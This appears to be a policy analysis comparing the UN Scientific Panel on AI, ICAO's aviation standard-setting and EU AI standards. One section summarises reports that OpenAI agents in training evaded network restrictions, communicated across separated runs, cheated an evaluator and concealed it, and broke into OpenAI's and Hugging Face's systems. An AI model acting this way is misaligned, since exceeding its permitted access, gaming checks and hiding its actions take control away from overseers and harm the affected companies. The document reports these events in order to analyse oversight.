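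In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about what they call a "smoothed broad consensus". They want the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, records of its deliberations and its replies to expert feedback. They also ask it to use calibrated language about uncertainty, as the IPCC already does.

The criticism is fair about disagreements among the members, but the report is better on disagreements between studies. In the section on jobs, the panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, alongside Danish data that show almost no effect. The panel also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI raises the risk that non-state groups will make biological weapons.

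In May, the Millennium Project (2026), a group that studies the future, relayed a message attributed to Bengio. According to the message, most panel members worried much more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power than about hypothetical dangers. It also predicted that the report would mention deception by AI systems but would not mention loss of control as a plausible consequence.

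In the published report, the panel went further, writing that deception was relevant to "loss-of-control scenarios" and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. Tucker and colleagues, who are outside critics, think the report gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and that its priorities mirror the research interests of some prominent members. Bengio had apparently feared the opposite, that the panel would play these risks down. The IPCC publishes drafts and review comments that let outsiders examine such disputes. Without similar records from the panel, we cannot tell whether new evidence, a compromise or an insistent co-chair changed the text.

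### The evidence dilemma

Both groups have used the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of deciding when to act on AI. Policymakers need evidence to make good rules, but AI may have changed by the time research produces clear results. A government that acts early may impose a costly rule that turns out to be useless, but if it waits, the harm may already have happened, or companies may have built their products around practices that are hard to change.

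The panel's figures show how quickly evidence goes out of date. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% by the spring of 2026, which left little room to distinguish very good models from better ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Ressa said at the launch that the report's numbers ran only to May, and that May already felt like a while ago.

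The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes several ways to shorten the delay. Researchers can keep building harder tests that require a model to carry out a task instead of answering questions. They can study a model's internal workings for signs of dangerous behaviour. They can also track what models do after release, through incident reports and anonymised usage data.

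Harder tests mostly need money, but the other remedies need things that developers control. A tool that reads a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest needs access that, for a closed model, only the developer can grant. Usage data also come from developers, and there is no common standard for analysing the data while protecting privacy. Even the developer of an open-weight model may not know what users are doing with it.

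Better evidence would also leave part of the dilemma unresolved. It can shorten the time between a new capability and a reliable measurement of it, but somebody still has to decide how much proof to require before imposing a rule. The panel has declined to make that decision, in keeping with its mandate, which allows it to inform policy but not prescribe it.

Shortly before the launch, the American government had allowed Anthropic to restore two models that it had made the company disable. An Al Jazeera journalist at the launch asked the co-chairs why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe policy.

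A strong argument against giving the panel regulatory duties is that companies and governments would have far more reason to fight over its scientific judgement if the same experts both judged how dangerous a model was and decided whether its developer could release it. Even without regulatory duties, the panel has some political influence, because its choice of which risks to study and how to describe them affects what governments discuss.

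### Employers and donors

Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page shows that Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is Salesforce's chief scientist. Among the other members, Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, now directs a Chinese research laboratory. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

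A panel with no one from industry would lack people who know how companies build and test their systems. Four industry members, or five if Sberbank is counted, cannot outvote 35 others. But under a rule that favours middle positions, a few determined members may be able to tone down a finding without winning a vote, and readers would not know that they had tried. The members have promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source. This promise does much less to limit the influence of salaries, shares and loyalty to colleagues.

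Tucker and colleagues note that the preliminary report contains no declarations of members' interests, which are standard in other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and adopt rules on when a member must step aside. They stress that they have no evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

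The same article discusses the panel's funding. The panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector, for contributions in cash and in kind. It does not state how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues propose a pooled fund, so that nobody could link a particular government's money to a particular report.

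The issue came up again on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper *Byline Times* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

A tie of this kind does not show that a donor changed the text. Four days earlier, the panel had published a brief that was very unflattering to OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with simple capture. But a donor with a stake in AI companies can benefit from a scientific body's choice of subject as well as from its conclusions, and a warning about one company may help its rivals. The panel would have been in a better position if it had disclosed the connections itself in July, when critics were already asking for details.

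Oweke says governments wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical help, because UN agencies compete for money and for mandates on AI. They did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates it, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. In September the panel stated that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This answers Tucker and colleagues' July question about whether governments could filter the text as they do at the IPCC. Tucker and colleagues would still prefer a formal barrier between the scientists and an office with its own policy mandate.

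### A dispute over the definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the preliminary report defines AI in a way that hides the people who make it. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and says that modern systems all learn from experience represented by data.

Salvaggio compares this with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored "designed to operate", but the UN panel removed it, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio fears that laws based on such a definition will treat harm as something machines do, when it often results from companies'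 decisions. He connects the wording to Bengio's interest in AI systems that act in ways their designers did not expect.

Salvaggio is right that the definition leaves out developers, and this matters because lawmakers do copy definitions from international documents. It is less clear that the definition shaped the rest of the report. He quotes a passage in which the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The panel also writes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". At the launch, Bengio told reporters that AI is "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". A standard setter specifying who must comply with a rule would have to add developers to the definition, but could find plenty of support for doing so elsewhere in the report.

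### What the panel could know about OpenAI's agents

The panel can issue thematic briefs between its annual reports. It published its first brief on 21 September 2026. The brief covered an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, and concerned AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. In February, at the session on the safety report, Bengio had called the rapid rise of agents that can use the internet and login credentials a key emerging risk.

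The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's page *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises how agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on their network access between May and July. The agents also communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

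The panel had no right to inspect either company. It relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. It credits these sources collectively, but readers can infer who held the original records from where each event happened.

| Finding | Who held the evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents evaded network restrictions and communicated between separate runs | OpenAI |
| Agents cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it | OpenAI |
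| Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Training can lead to misaligned goals and to cheating for reward | Published research |

The break-in at Hugging Face is the easiest of these events to corroborate, because a second company had its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI. METR's investigation provides an important outside check on the events inside OpenAI, but METR could examine OpenAI's internal records only if OpenAI gave it access. An investigator who depends on a company's permission can confirm or correct what the company shows, but has more trouble finding out what the company has left out.

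OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how the company's explanation of the break-in changed over the summer. OpenAI first understood it mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, ones that conflicted with their developers' intentions, to solve hard tasks. It also disclosed that the model mainly responsible was a highly capable research model used only internally. A body limited to testing public systems could not have tested it.

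The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. A more serious possibility, in its view, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It does not estimate how likely a severe case is, and it warns that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

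The balance between the two explanations has legal consequences. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents draws attention away from management's decisions and may help the company's defence. Their worry is reasonable, though misalignment is an awkward excuse for a company that sells agents. A company can also be at fault for both its training methods and its security. The panel mentioned both, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence needed to decide how much each contributed, such as training records and internal warnings.

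The brief shows that an assessment body can respond quickly. It came out about two months after the incident ended, while an IPCC report takes years. The speed had a drawback, since thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to Oweke, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". The panel kept to its mandate by describing how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar dangers without recommending any of their approaches. It also observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good reason for an international body to collect reports of them.

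The panel has to request information that other investigators can demand. Nguyen and colleagues report that a United States Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident. If these investigators find documents that contradict OpenAI's account, the panel can correct its brief promptly. It has said it will post updated versions and keep the earlier ones available, whereas the IPCC's error protocol does not allow corrections based on later findings.

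## How ICAO adopts aviation standards

Governments can ignore what the IPCC or the UN panel publishes without explaining themselves. They have less freedom with the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states. ICAO maintains more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) in 19 annexes to its founding treaty and six sets of procedures. A state must either comply with a standard or notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. States have no such duty for recommended practices, but ICAO's Assembly, where every member state has a vote, has urged them to report departures from those too.

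Several proposals for an AI regulator take ICAO as their model, partly because it can adopt a technical rule for almost every country without negotiating a new treaty.

### One rule from proposal to applicability

ICAO (2024) traces a recent change, Amendment 53, to proposals from its Air Traffic Management Operations Panel. The amendment concerned a worldwide system for tracking aircraft and locating those in distress. A panel is a group of specialists who draft text on one technical subject. Some panels include people from airlines', manufacturers' and pilots' associations as well as governments.

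A panel sends its draft to the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's senior technical body. Its 19 members have experience in aeronautics. States nominate them, and ICAO's Council appoints them. The Council consists of 36 states and governs ICAO between Assemblies. The commission reviews the draft, consults states and international organisations, and then makes a final recommendation to the Council. Outsiders have the best chance of changing a draft if they object early. IFALPA (2016), the international pilots' federation, describes the commission's final review as a very limited opportunity because it leaves little room for major changes.

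If the Council adopts the amendment, it also sets two dates. The amendment becomes part of the annex on the effective date unless a majority of states has disapproved it, and states have to start applying it on the applicability date. For Amendment 53, these dates were 22 July and 28 November 2024. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 25 to Annex 6, Part III* (2024) gives the deadlines for states to respond to a change in the helicopter rules. The Council adopted the change on 18 March 2024, and states had until 22 July to disapprove it and until 28 October to report differences.

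| Stage | Who acts | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and drafting | States or outside organisations, then an expert panel | About two years from the proposal to the Council's vote |
| Review and consultation | Air Navigation Commission, with comments from states and organisations | Part of the same two years |
| Adoption | Council | One meeting |
| Period for disapproval | All member states | About four months in the 2024 examples |
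| Preparation | National regulators and industry | About four more months in 2024, but well over two years for aircraft tracking |

The two-year figure is ICAO's own estimate, and an urgent proposal can move faster. But newer models can overtake a frontier AI model in less time than an ordinary aviation standard takes to reach a vote.

### The treaty behind the procedure

ICAO's authority comes from the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention. In Article 37, states promise to work towards the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules and direct ICAO to adopt standards for that purpose. Article 54(l) gives this task to the Council, which attaches the standards to the treaty as annexes.

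Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote of the Council to adopt an annex, which now means 24 of its 36 members. The annex, or a later amendment to it, then takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all member states registers disapproval in that time. ICAO has 193 members, so 97 would have to object, and a state that does nothing counts as accepting. At the IPCC, by contrast, a single delegation can hold up a sentence by refusing to agree.

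Governments often settle their positions before the vote. In 2020, because of the pandemic, ICAO proposed delaying a requirement for longer-running cockpit voice recorders. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2020/1584* (2020) committed the seven EU countries then on the ICAO Council to support the delay. It also committed all EU countries not to disapprove the amendment afterwards and to notify ICAO that they complied.

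Amending the Convention itself takes far longer. Under Article 94, two-thirds of the Assembly must approve the change and at least two-thirds of the member states must then ratify it, which would now mean 129 ratifications. Inaction by governments therefore delays an amendment, whereas it helps a new standard take effect. The amendment binds only the states that ratify it. In 1989 and 1990 the Assembly approved amendments to enlarge the Air Navigation Commission from 15 members to 19 and the Council from 33 to 36. The foreword to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) lists both as not yet in force in January 2000. The amendments only added seats, but each government still had to complete its own ratification procedure.

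### Why a standard binds less than it seems

Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. The state must notify ICAO of the difference, and the Council then informs all the other states. Nobody has to approve the difference, and Article 38 sets no limit on how large it may be. The treaty gives states 60 days from the adoption of an amendment to report that they will not follow it, but the deadline for the helicopter amendment was more than seven months after adoption.

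This right to opt out is probably one reason governments accept a procedure in which 24 states can make a rule for 193. A state that loses the vote, or has no seat on the Council, can keep its own practice by filing a difference. Without that right, governments would have much more reason to demand a veto.

A state that opts out of a standard can still face restrictions abroad. Under Article 33, other countries have to recognise its airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's minimum standards. Under Article 40, an aircraft whose certificate records a failure to meet a standard needs permission from each country it enters. Over the high seas, Article 12 applies the international rules of the air directly. Much of the pressure to comply therefore comes from countries where a state's airlines want to land. An AI standard would need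 an equivalent source of pressure, because a developer can serve foreign customers from data centres at home.

Manufacturers also get some protection under Article 41, which exempts an aircraft type from a new airworthiness standard if its maker submits the prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption.

### Tracking aircraft after MH370

After Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, ICAO soon called a special meeting on flight tracking. It spent the rest of the year developing a plan for tracking aircraft in normal flight, in abnormal situations and in distress. On 3 February 2015, a safety conference with more than 850 participants recommended a first step, a standard for tracking aircraft every 15 minutes. Airlines would be free to choose the technology. ICAO's *States recommend new flight tracking performance standard* (2015) announced an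 "expedited process" in which states would receive the draft for comment by the end of the month and the Council might adopt it that autumn.

The Council had adopted the standard by early December, about ten months after the conference's recommendation. According to AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015), it covers commercial aircraft that weigh more than 59,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) and have more than 19 passenger seats, on oceanic and some other routes. It became effective in March 2016 and applicable on 8 November 2018, 56 months after the aircraft vanished. More than half of those months followed the Council's vote, while regulators and airlines prepared.

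National regulators were still unevenly prepared. India had written the standard into its own rules, and in October 2018 its regulator issued a circular explaining it to operators. Shortly before the deadline, Aviation Today (2018) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator and the largest in the world, had published no such guidance. Airlines can follow an ICAO standard without waiting for their regulator, so American aircraft may still have been tracked. But American airlines could not tell from ICAO's adoption of the standard alone what the FAA would require.

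Tracking aircraft in distress proved harder. On 2 March 2016 the Council adopted a requirement for new large aircraft to transmit their position automatically when in distress. The amendment became applicable in November 2016, but the requirement covered only aircraft that received their first airworthiness certificate on or after 1 January 2021. ICAO later postponed the requirement because equipment makers were not ready. It explained in Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate* that countries "wouldn't be able to realistically enforce the original deadline".

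ICAO moved the date to 2023. After the pandemic it changed the rule again to cover aircraft new from January 2024 and require installation by 1 January 2025. Each new date needed another amendment. The United States raised this rigidity at the Assembly in *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*.

In late December 2024, ICAO's *Status of Contracting States' Implementation of Standards* (2024) acknowledged that some manufacturers would miss even the last date because equipment certification was running late, and that some states were granting exemptions. ICAO reminded those states of their duty to report differences under Article 38. Almost eleven years after the loss of MH370, the standard was applicable, but some new aircraft did not meet it.

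### The ban on lithium-ion battery cargo

When one cell overheats in a lithium-ion battery, the rechargeable kind in phones and laptops, it can make the cells around it overheat too. In 2015 the international associations of aircraft manufacturers and pilots warned that a fire in a dense shipment of these batteries could overwhelm the fire protection in an aircraft's hold. They asked ICAO to keep such shipments off passenger aircraft until someone found a safer way to carry them. ICAO had already banned cargo shipments of lithium metal batteries, which are not rechargeable, from passenger aircraft.

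ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel voted 11 to 7 against a ban on 28 October 2015. The ballot was secret, but the result leaked. The Loadstar lists the United States, Russia, Brazil, China and Spain in favour of the ban, along with the pilots' and manufacturers' organisations. Ten countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, voted against it, as did the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. Claims Journal's *UN Panel Rejects Rechargable Battery Ban on Air Shipments Despite Fire Risk* (2015) noted that ICAO would normally follow the panel.

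The panel instead proposed shipping batteries at no more than 30% of full charge. FAA tests had shown that, at this level, fire did not spread in most of the cells tested. The battery industry argued for 55%. Jackman (2016) reports in *Battery Ban Recommended* that the panel's majority thought the charge limit and smaller shipments would reduce the risk to an acceptable level without the damage to commerce that a ban would cause.

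The Air Navigation Commission disagreed with its own panel and recommended a ban on 27 January 2016. The Council adopted it on 22 February, and it took effect on 1 April. A battery trade association called the commission's decision an "unprecedented departure from ICAO's procedures". But the panel had weighed trade as well as safety, which is a good reason for a separate technical body to check its conclusion.

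| Step | 15-minute tracking | Battery ban |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | MH370 disappears, March 2014 | Manufacturers and pilots warn of fires, 2015 |
| Expert advice | Conference recommends the standard, 3 February 2015 | Panel rejects a ban, 28 October 2015; commission recommends one, 27 January 2016 |
| Council decision | Late 2015 | 22 February 2016 |
| Airlines have to comply | 8 November 2018 | 1 April 2016 |

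The ban took effect only about five months after the panel's vote, partly because its legal form allowed a faster procedure. ICAO's *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2016) shows that the Council made the ban by changing a detailed manual rather than the annex. The Article 90 procedure covers only annexes, so the Council did not have to wait for states to register disapproval, and the ban could take effect 39 days after the Council's vote.

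The cargo ban took effect sooner mainly because airlines only had to refuse certain cargo, whereas distress tracking depended on equipment that companies had to design, certify and install. ICAO also already had test results and a precedent in the lithium metal ban. It described the new ban as temporary, until a packaging standard was ready, which may have made it easier for reluctant states to accept. For AI, this suggests that a rule against releasing something could take effect quickly, while a rule requiring a safeguard that nobody had yet built would probably be delayed, as distress tracking was.

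Quick adoption did not guarantee compliance. Glyn Hughes, IATA's head of cargo, told The Loadstar that most incidents involved counterfeit, badly packed or undeclared batteries, so a ban would stop only legitimate shipments. In August 2015 a handler at Heathrow had noticed smoke coming from a shipment labelled as compliant, and Britain's aviation regulator found that the batteries' test report was counterfeit. ICAO itself worried that the ban would lead more shippers to misdeclare batteries, and asked states to increase surveillance. Hughes was right that a rule does not stop a dishonest shipper, but tests had shown that a dense shipment of properly declared batteries could also produce a fire too large for the aircraft's systems.

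### Industry expertise and the carbon dioxide standard

ICAO depends on outsiders for much of its technical knowledge. National regulators run tests, as the FAA did with batteries. Manufacturers know what an aircraft can withstand and when new equipment will be ready, and airlines know how a rule would work in daily operations. IATA's *ICAO Global Aeronautical Distress & Safety System (GADSS) and Autonomous Distress Tracking* describes the association as "instrumental" in designing the distress system. ICAO also leaves some detailed specifications to others. It asked SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, to develop the packaging standard for batteries.

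Industry does not always push for weaker rules. Aircraft manufacturers wanted a stricter rule on batteries than airlines did. Manufacturers earn nothing from carrying batteries and have a lot to lose if one of their aircraft burns, while airlines lose freight income under a ban.

Environmental standards are a harder test, because strict limits can cost manufacturers and airlines money. ICAO's Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection drafts these standards. *Overview of the Thirteenth Cycle of the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection* (Lunter and Dickson, 2025) describes a committee of 33 member states, with 22 observers (12 organisations and 10 states) and more than 1,200 contributing experts. Observers take part in the work but not in the final decisions. The discussions stay confidential until the Council has approved the results and decided what to publish.

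The committee agreed the first carbon dioxide standard for aircraft in February 2016, after six years of work. According to ICAO's *Climate Change Technology Standards*, the standard has applied to new designs since 2020 and, since 2023, to existing designs that manufacturers change in certain ways. From 2028, manufacturers will have to modify any existing design that fails the standard so that it complies, or stop producing it.

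There is strong evidence that the standard required little. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted matching limits and forecast "no costs and no emission reductions", explaining that the ICAO standard followed existing technology, as Mondaq's *EPA Implements Clean Air Act Authority to Finalize Greenhouse Gas Emission Standards* reports. *Fuel Burn of New Commercial Jet Aircraft* (2025), by the clean transport research group ICCT, notes that the average new aircraft delivered in 2019 already beat the standard by 6%, nine years before the production cut-off. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, was more positive when the committee reached its agreement. Its article *UN agency's new efficiency standard takes first step on aircraft carbon emissions* called the limits for large new designs apparently ambitious, but those for aircraft already in production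 less so.

Critics blame industry influence. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025) counted 14 industry delegates for every environmental delegate at the committee's February 2025 meeting. InfluenceMap, which studies corporate lobbying on climate policy, also objects that the committee bars the media, has delegates sign non-disclosure agreements and does not release participants' submissions. The Guardian's *Revealed* reports that 125 of the 439 delegates at the 2022 meeting came from the aviation industry, including at least 16 who sat in national delegations.

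In Eco-Business' *UN aviation body pushes back on transparency, influence concerns on sustainability talks*, an ICAO spokesperson responded to an earlier InfluenceMap report by saying that only countries make decisions at ICAO meetings and that industry observers supply technical expertise. The spokesperson said that non-disclosure agreements were "not unusual" in standard setting because experts need to discuss privileged technical information freely, and that ICAO is not told whether national representatives also work for companies.

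That last admission weakens the rest of the reply, because if ICAO does not know which national delegates work for companies, it cannot show that the people who decide are independent of the people who advise. Industry also has a vote in some expert groups, as IATA did on the battery ban, but those groups can only make recommendations. The Chicago Convention bars state representatives on the Council from having a financial interest in an international airline, but the rule does not cover the committee's delegates or interests in manufacturers.

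Still, the number of industry delegates does not show that industry weakened the standard. The committee judges proposals partly on whether they are technically feasible and economically reasonable. Even without lobbying, members who apply those criteria cautiously could choose a limit that most new aircraft already meet. Outsiders would need to see early drafts and the comments on them, as they can at the IPCC, to tell whether lobbying or caution explains the limit. ICAO could publish much more than it does and still protect trade secrets.

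At its February 2025 meeting the committee proposed tightening the carbon dioxide limits by 10% for large aircraft and 3% for small ones. ICCT had called for 15% just before the meeting. Flying's *ICAO Adopts Stricter CO2, Noise Standards for New Aircraft* reports that ICAO has since adopted stricter limits, which apply to new designs from 2031. Under the committee's proposal, existing designs would have until 2035 to comply.

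### The differences that states report and fail to report

The right to opt out works only if states use it openly, because pilots and foreign regulators need to know where national practice differs from the international rule. Under Article 38, they depend on each government to report these differences.

ICAO's audits found that more than 70% of member states had no effective system for identifying differences from its standards and notifying ICAO of them, according to an ICAO manual excerpted by GlobalSpec. The figure does not show how many states break the standards or never file a difference.

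Replies to ICAO's letters were also scarce. In a 2018 presentation on Annex 9, which covers border formalities such as customs and immigration, ICAO reported fewer than 50 responses to letters about amendments, roughly a quarter of its membership. It concluded that it did not know whether many states had put most of the annex into practice. Letters about specific standards got more replies, so the work of checking a long amendment against national law may be part of the problem.

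Counting the differences that states file would not show how well they comply. A government with capable lawyers may report dozens of small departures, while another may report none because nobody has checked. Some differences are national rules stricter than ICAO's, which form one of the three categories ICAO uses to sort differences (European Commission, 2025).

States have also struggled to decide what counts as a difference. In 2013, ICAO found that its guidance on this needed to be clearer and more consistent, and it now has an electronic system for filing differences. Practical difficulties remain, even in Europe. ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025) describes a July 2025 workshop where officials from 15 European countries discussed how to compare their national laws with Annex 9, find differences across several government departments, and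 keep evidence for ICAO's auditors.

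## How AI standards are written today

AI standards are written in two ways. Technical committees negotiate some until few members still object, and experts appointed by a public authority write others to a deadline. No organisation can adopt an AI rule for almost every country by a two-thirds vote, as ICAO's Council can for aviation. The European Union (EU) has used both committees and appointed experts under its AI Act of 2024, so we can compare how long each method takes.

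### How the committees reach consensus

The main international committee on AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It belongs to two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up JTC 21 in June 2021. This committee writes AI standards for Europe, including those that support the AI Act.

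ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus in their common rules of procedure as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also have tried to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. The committee's leaders judge whether an objection has enough support to count as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. They can go ahead if they fail, but the objectors can appeal. These rules give a lone objector much less power than at the IPCC and give the chair more.

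National bodies also vote. Those that commit themselves to active work on a committee are its participating members.

| Stage | What happens | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members voting must agree, and four or five must promise experts | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | None |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the chair judges whether there is consensus | 8 weeks for each draft |
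| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks |
| Final approval | They vote again if the text has changed technically | 6 weeks |

A draft passes the enquiry or the final vote if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments are not counted. If 30 participating members and six other national bodies vote, the draft needs at least 20 votes in favour from the 30, and ten votes against from any of the 36 would defeat it.

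The periods in the table add up to 38 weeks, excluding writing and revision. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. The first edition of a standard can stand for up to five years before its first compulsory review.

When a subject is "still under development", committees can publish a Technical Specification instead of a full standard. A Technical Specification can contain requirements and needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members voting. Two specifications with different technical solutions can coexist. For frontier AI, this format would be more honest than a full standard because it would not imply that experts had settled on one method.

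### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. Dr. Datenschutz's German guide, *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* (2026), explains that it is a standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its work. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside auditor checks that the procedures exist and that staff follow them.

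ISO/IEC 42001 sets the same requirements for a frontier developer as for a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers. It names no dangerous capability that a developer must test for and no level of risk at which the developer must stop. Two developers could use different tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, set different thresholds, and both obtain certificates. Although a certificate is fair evidence that a company is well organised, it is therefore poor evidence that the company's models are safe.

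### Europe's late standards

The EU gives some standards a much stronger legal effect. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explains that it first asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard. When they deliver it, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show otherwise.

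For the AI Act, these standards cover high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. On 19 October, 41 months after its request, the Commission announced that it had cited this standard, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

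Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the limited resources of the standards bodies and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. Existing international standards also lacked some of what the AI Act requires, so JTC 21 could not simply adopt them. The Commission also made its request 14 months before the final Act was published, so the experts spent more than a year writing technical detail for a law that politicians were still changing.

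In October 2025 the standards bodies took what they called exceptional measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. A draft that passed the public enquiry could also skip the formal vote that normally follows. The European trade union confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that the boards had paused new projects outside the Commission's request. These measures saved time by limiting participation. Experts who had not already been active could not join the drafting group, and national bodies could lose their chance to vote on changes made after the enquiry.

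The measures came too late to prevent a delay to the legal deadlines. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the European Parliament and Council (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules for uses such as recruitment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

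The sixteen-month postponement also means that more high-risk systems may never have to meet the new requirements. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the new date, it can generally keep selling the same model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly.

The Commission had proposed making the start date depend on whether standards and other support were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This was sensible, because under the Commission's proposal a committee with an industry majority could have postponed the industry's own obligations by working slowly. Fixed dates weaken the incentive to delay, although companies have now seen lawmakers move the dates once.

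### The Code of Practice

The EU used the faster route to write rules for general-purpose models. Developers of these models had legal duties under the AI Act from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office needed a document that explained how to meet them. It appointed independent experts to chair the four working groups that drafted it. One of the chairs was Bengio, who has also assessed evidence on AI risk for governments in a separate body.

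Drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants on 30 September 2024. The chairs published three drafts for comment and released the final version on 10 July 2025. It was ten weeks late, but the process took just over nine months.

| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
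| Who drafts | Members of JTC 21 | Chairs appointed by the AI Office |
| Start | May 2023 | September 2024 |
| First deadline | April 2025 | May 2025 |
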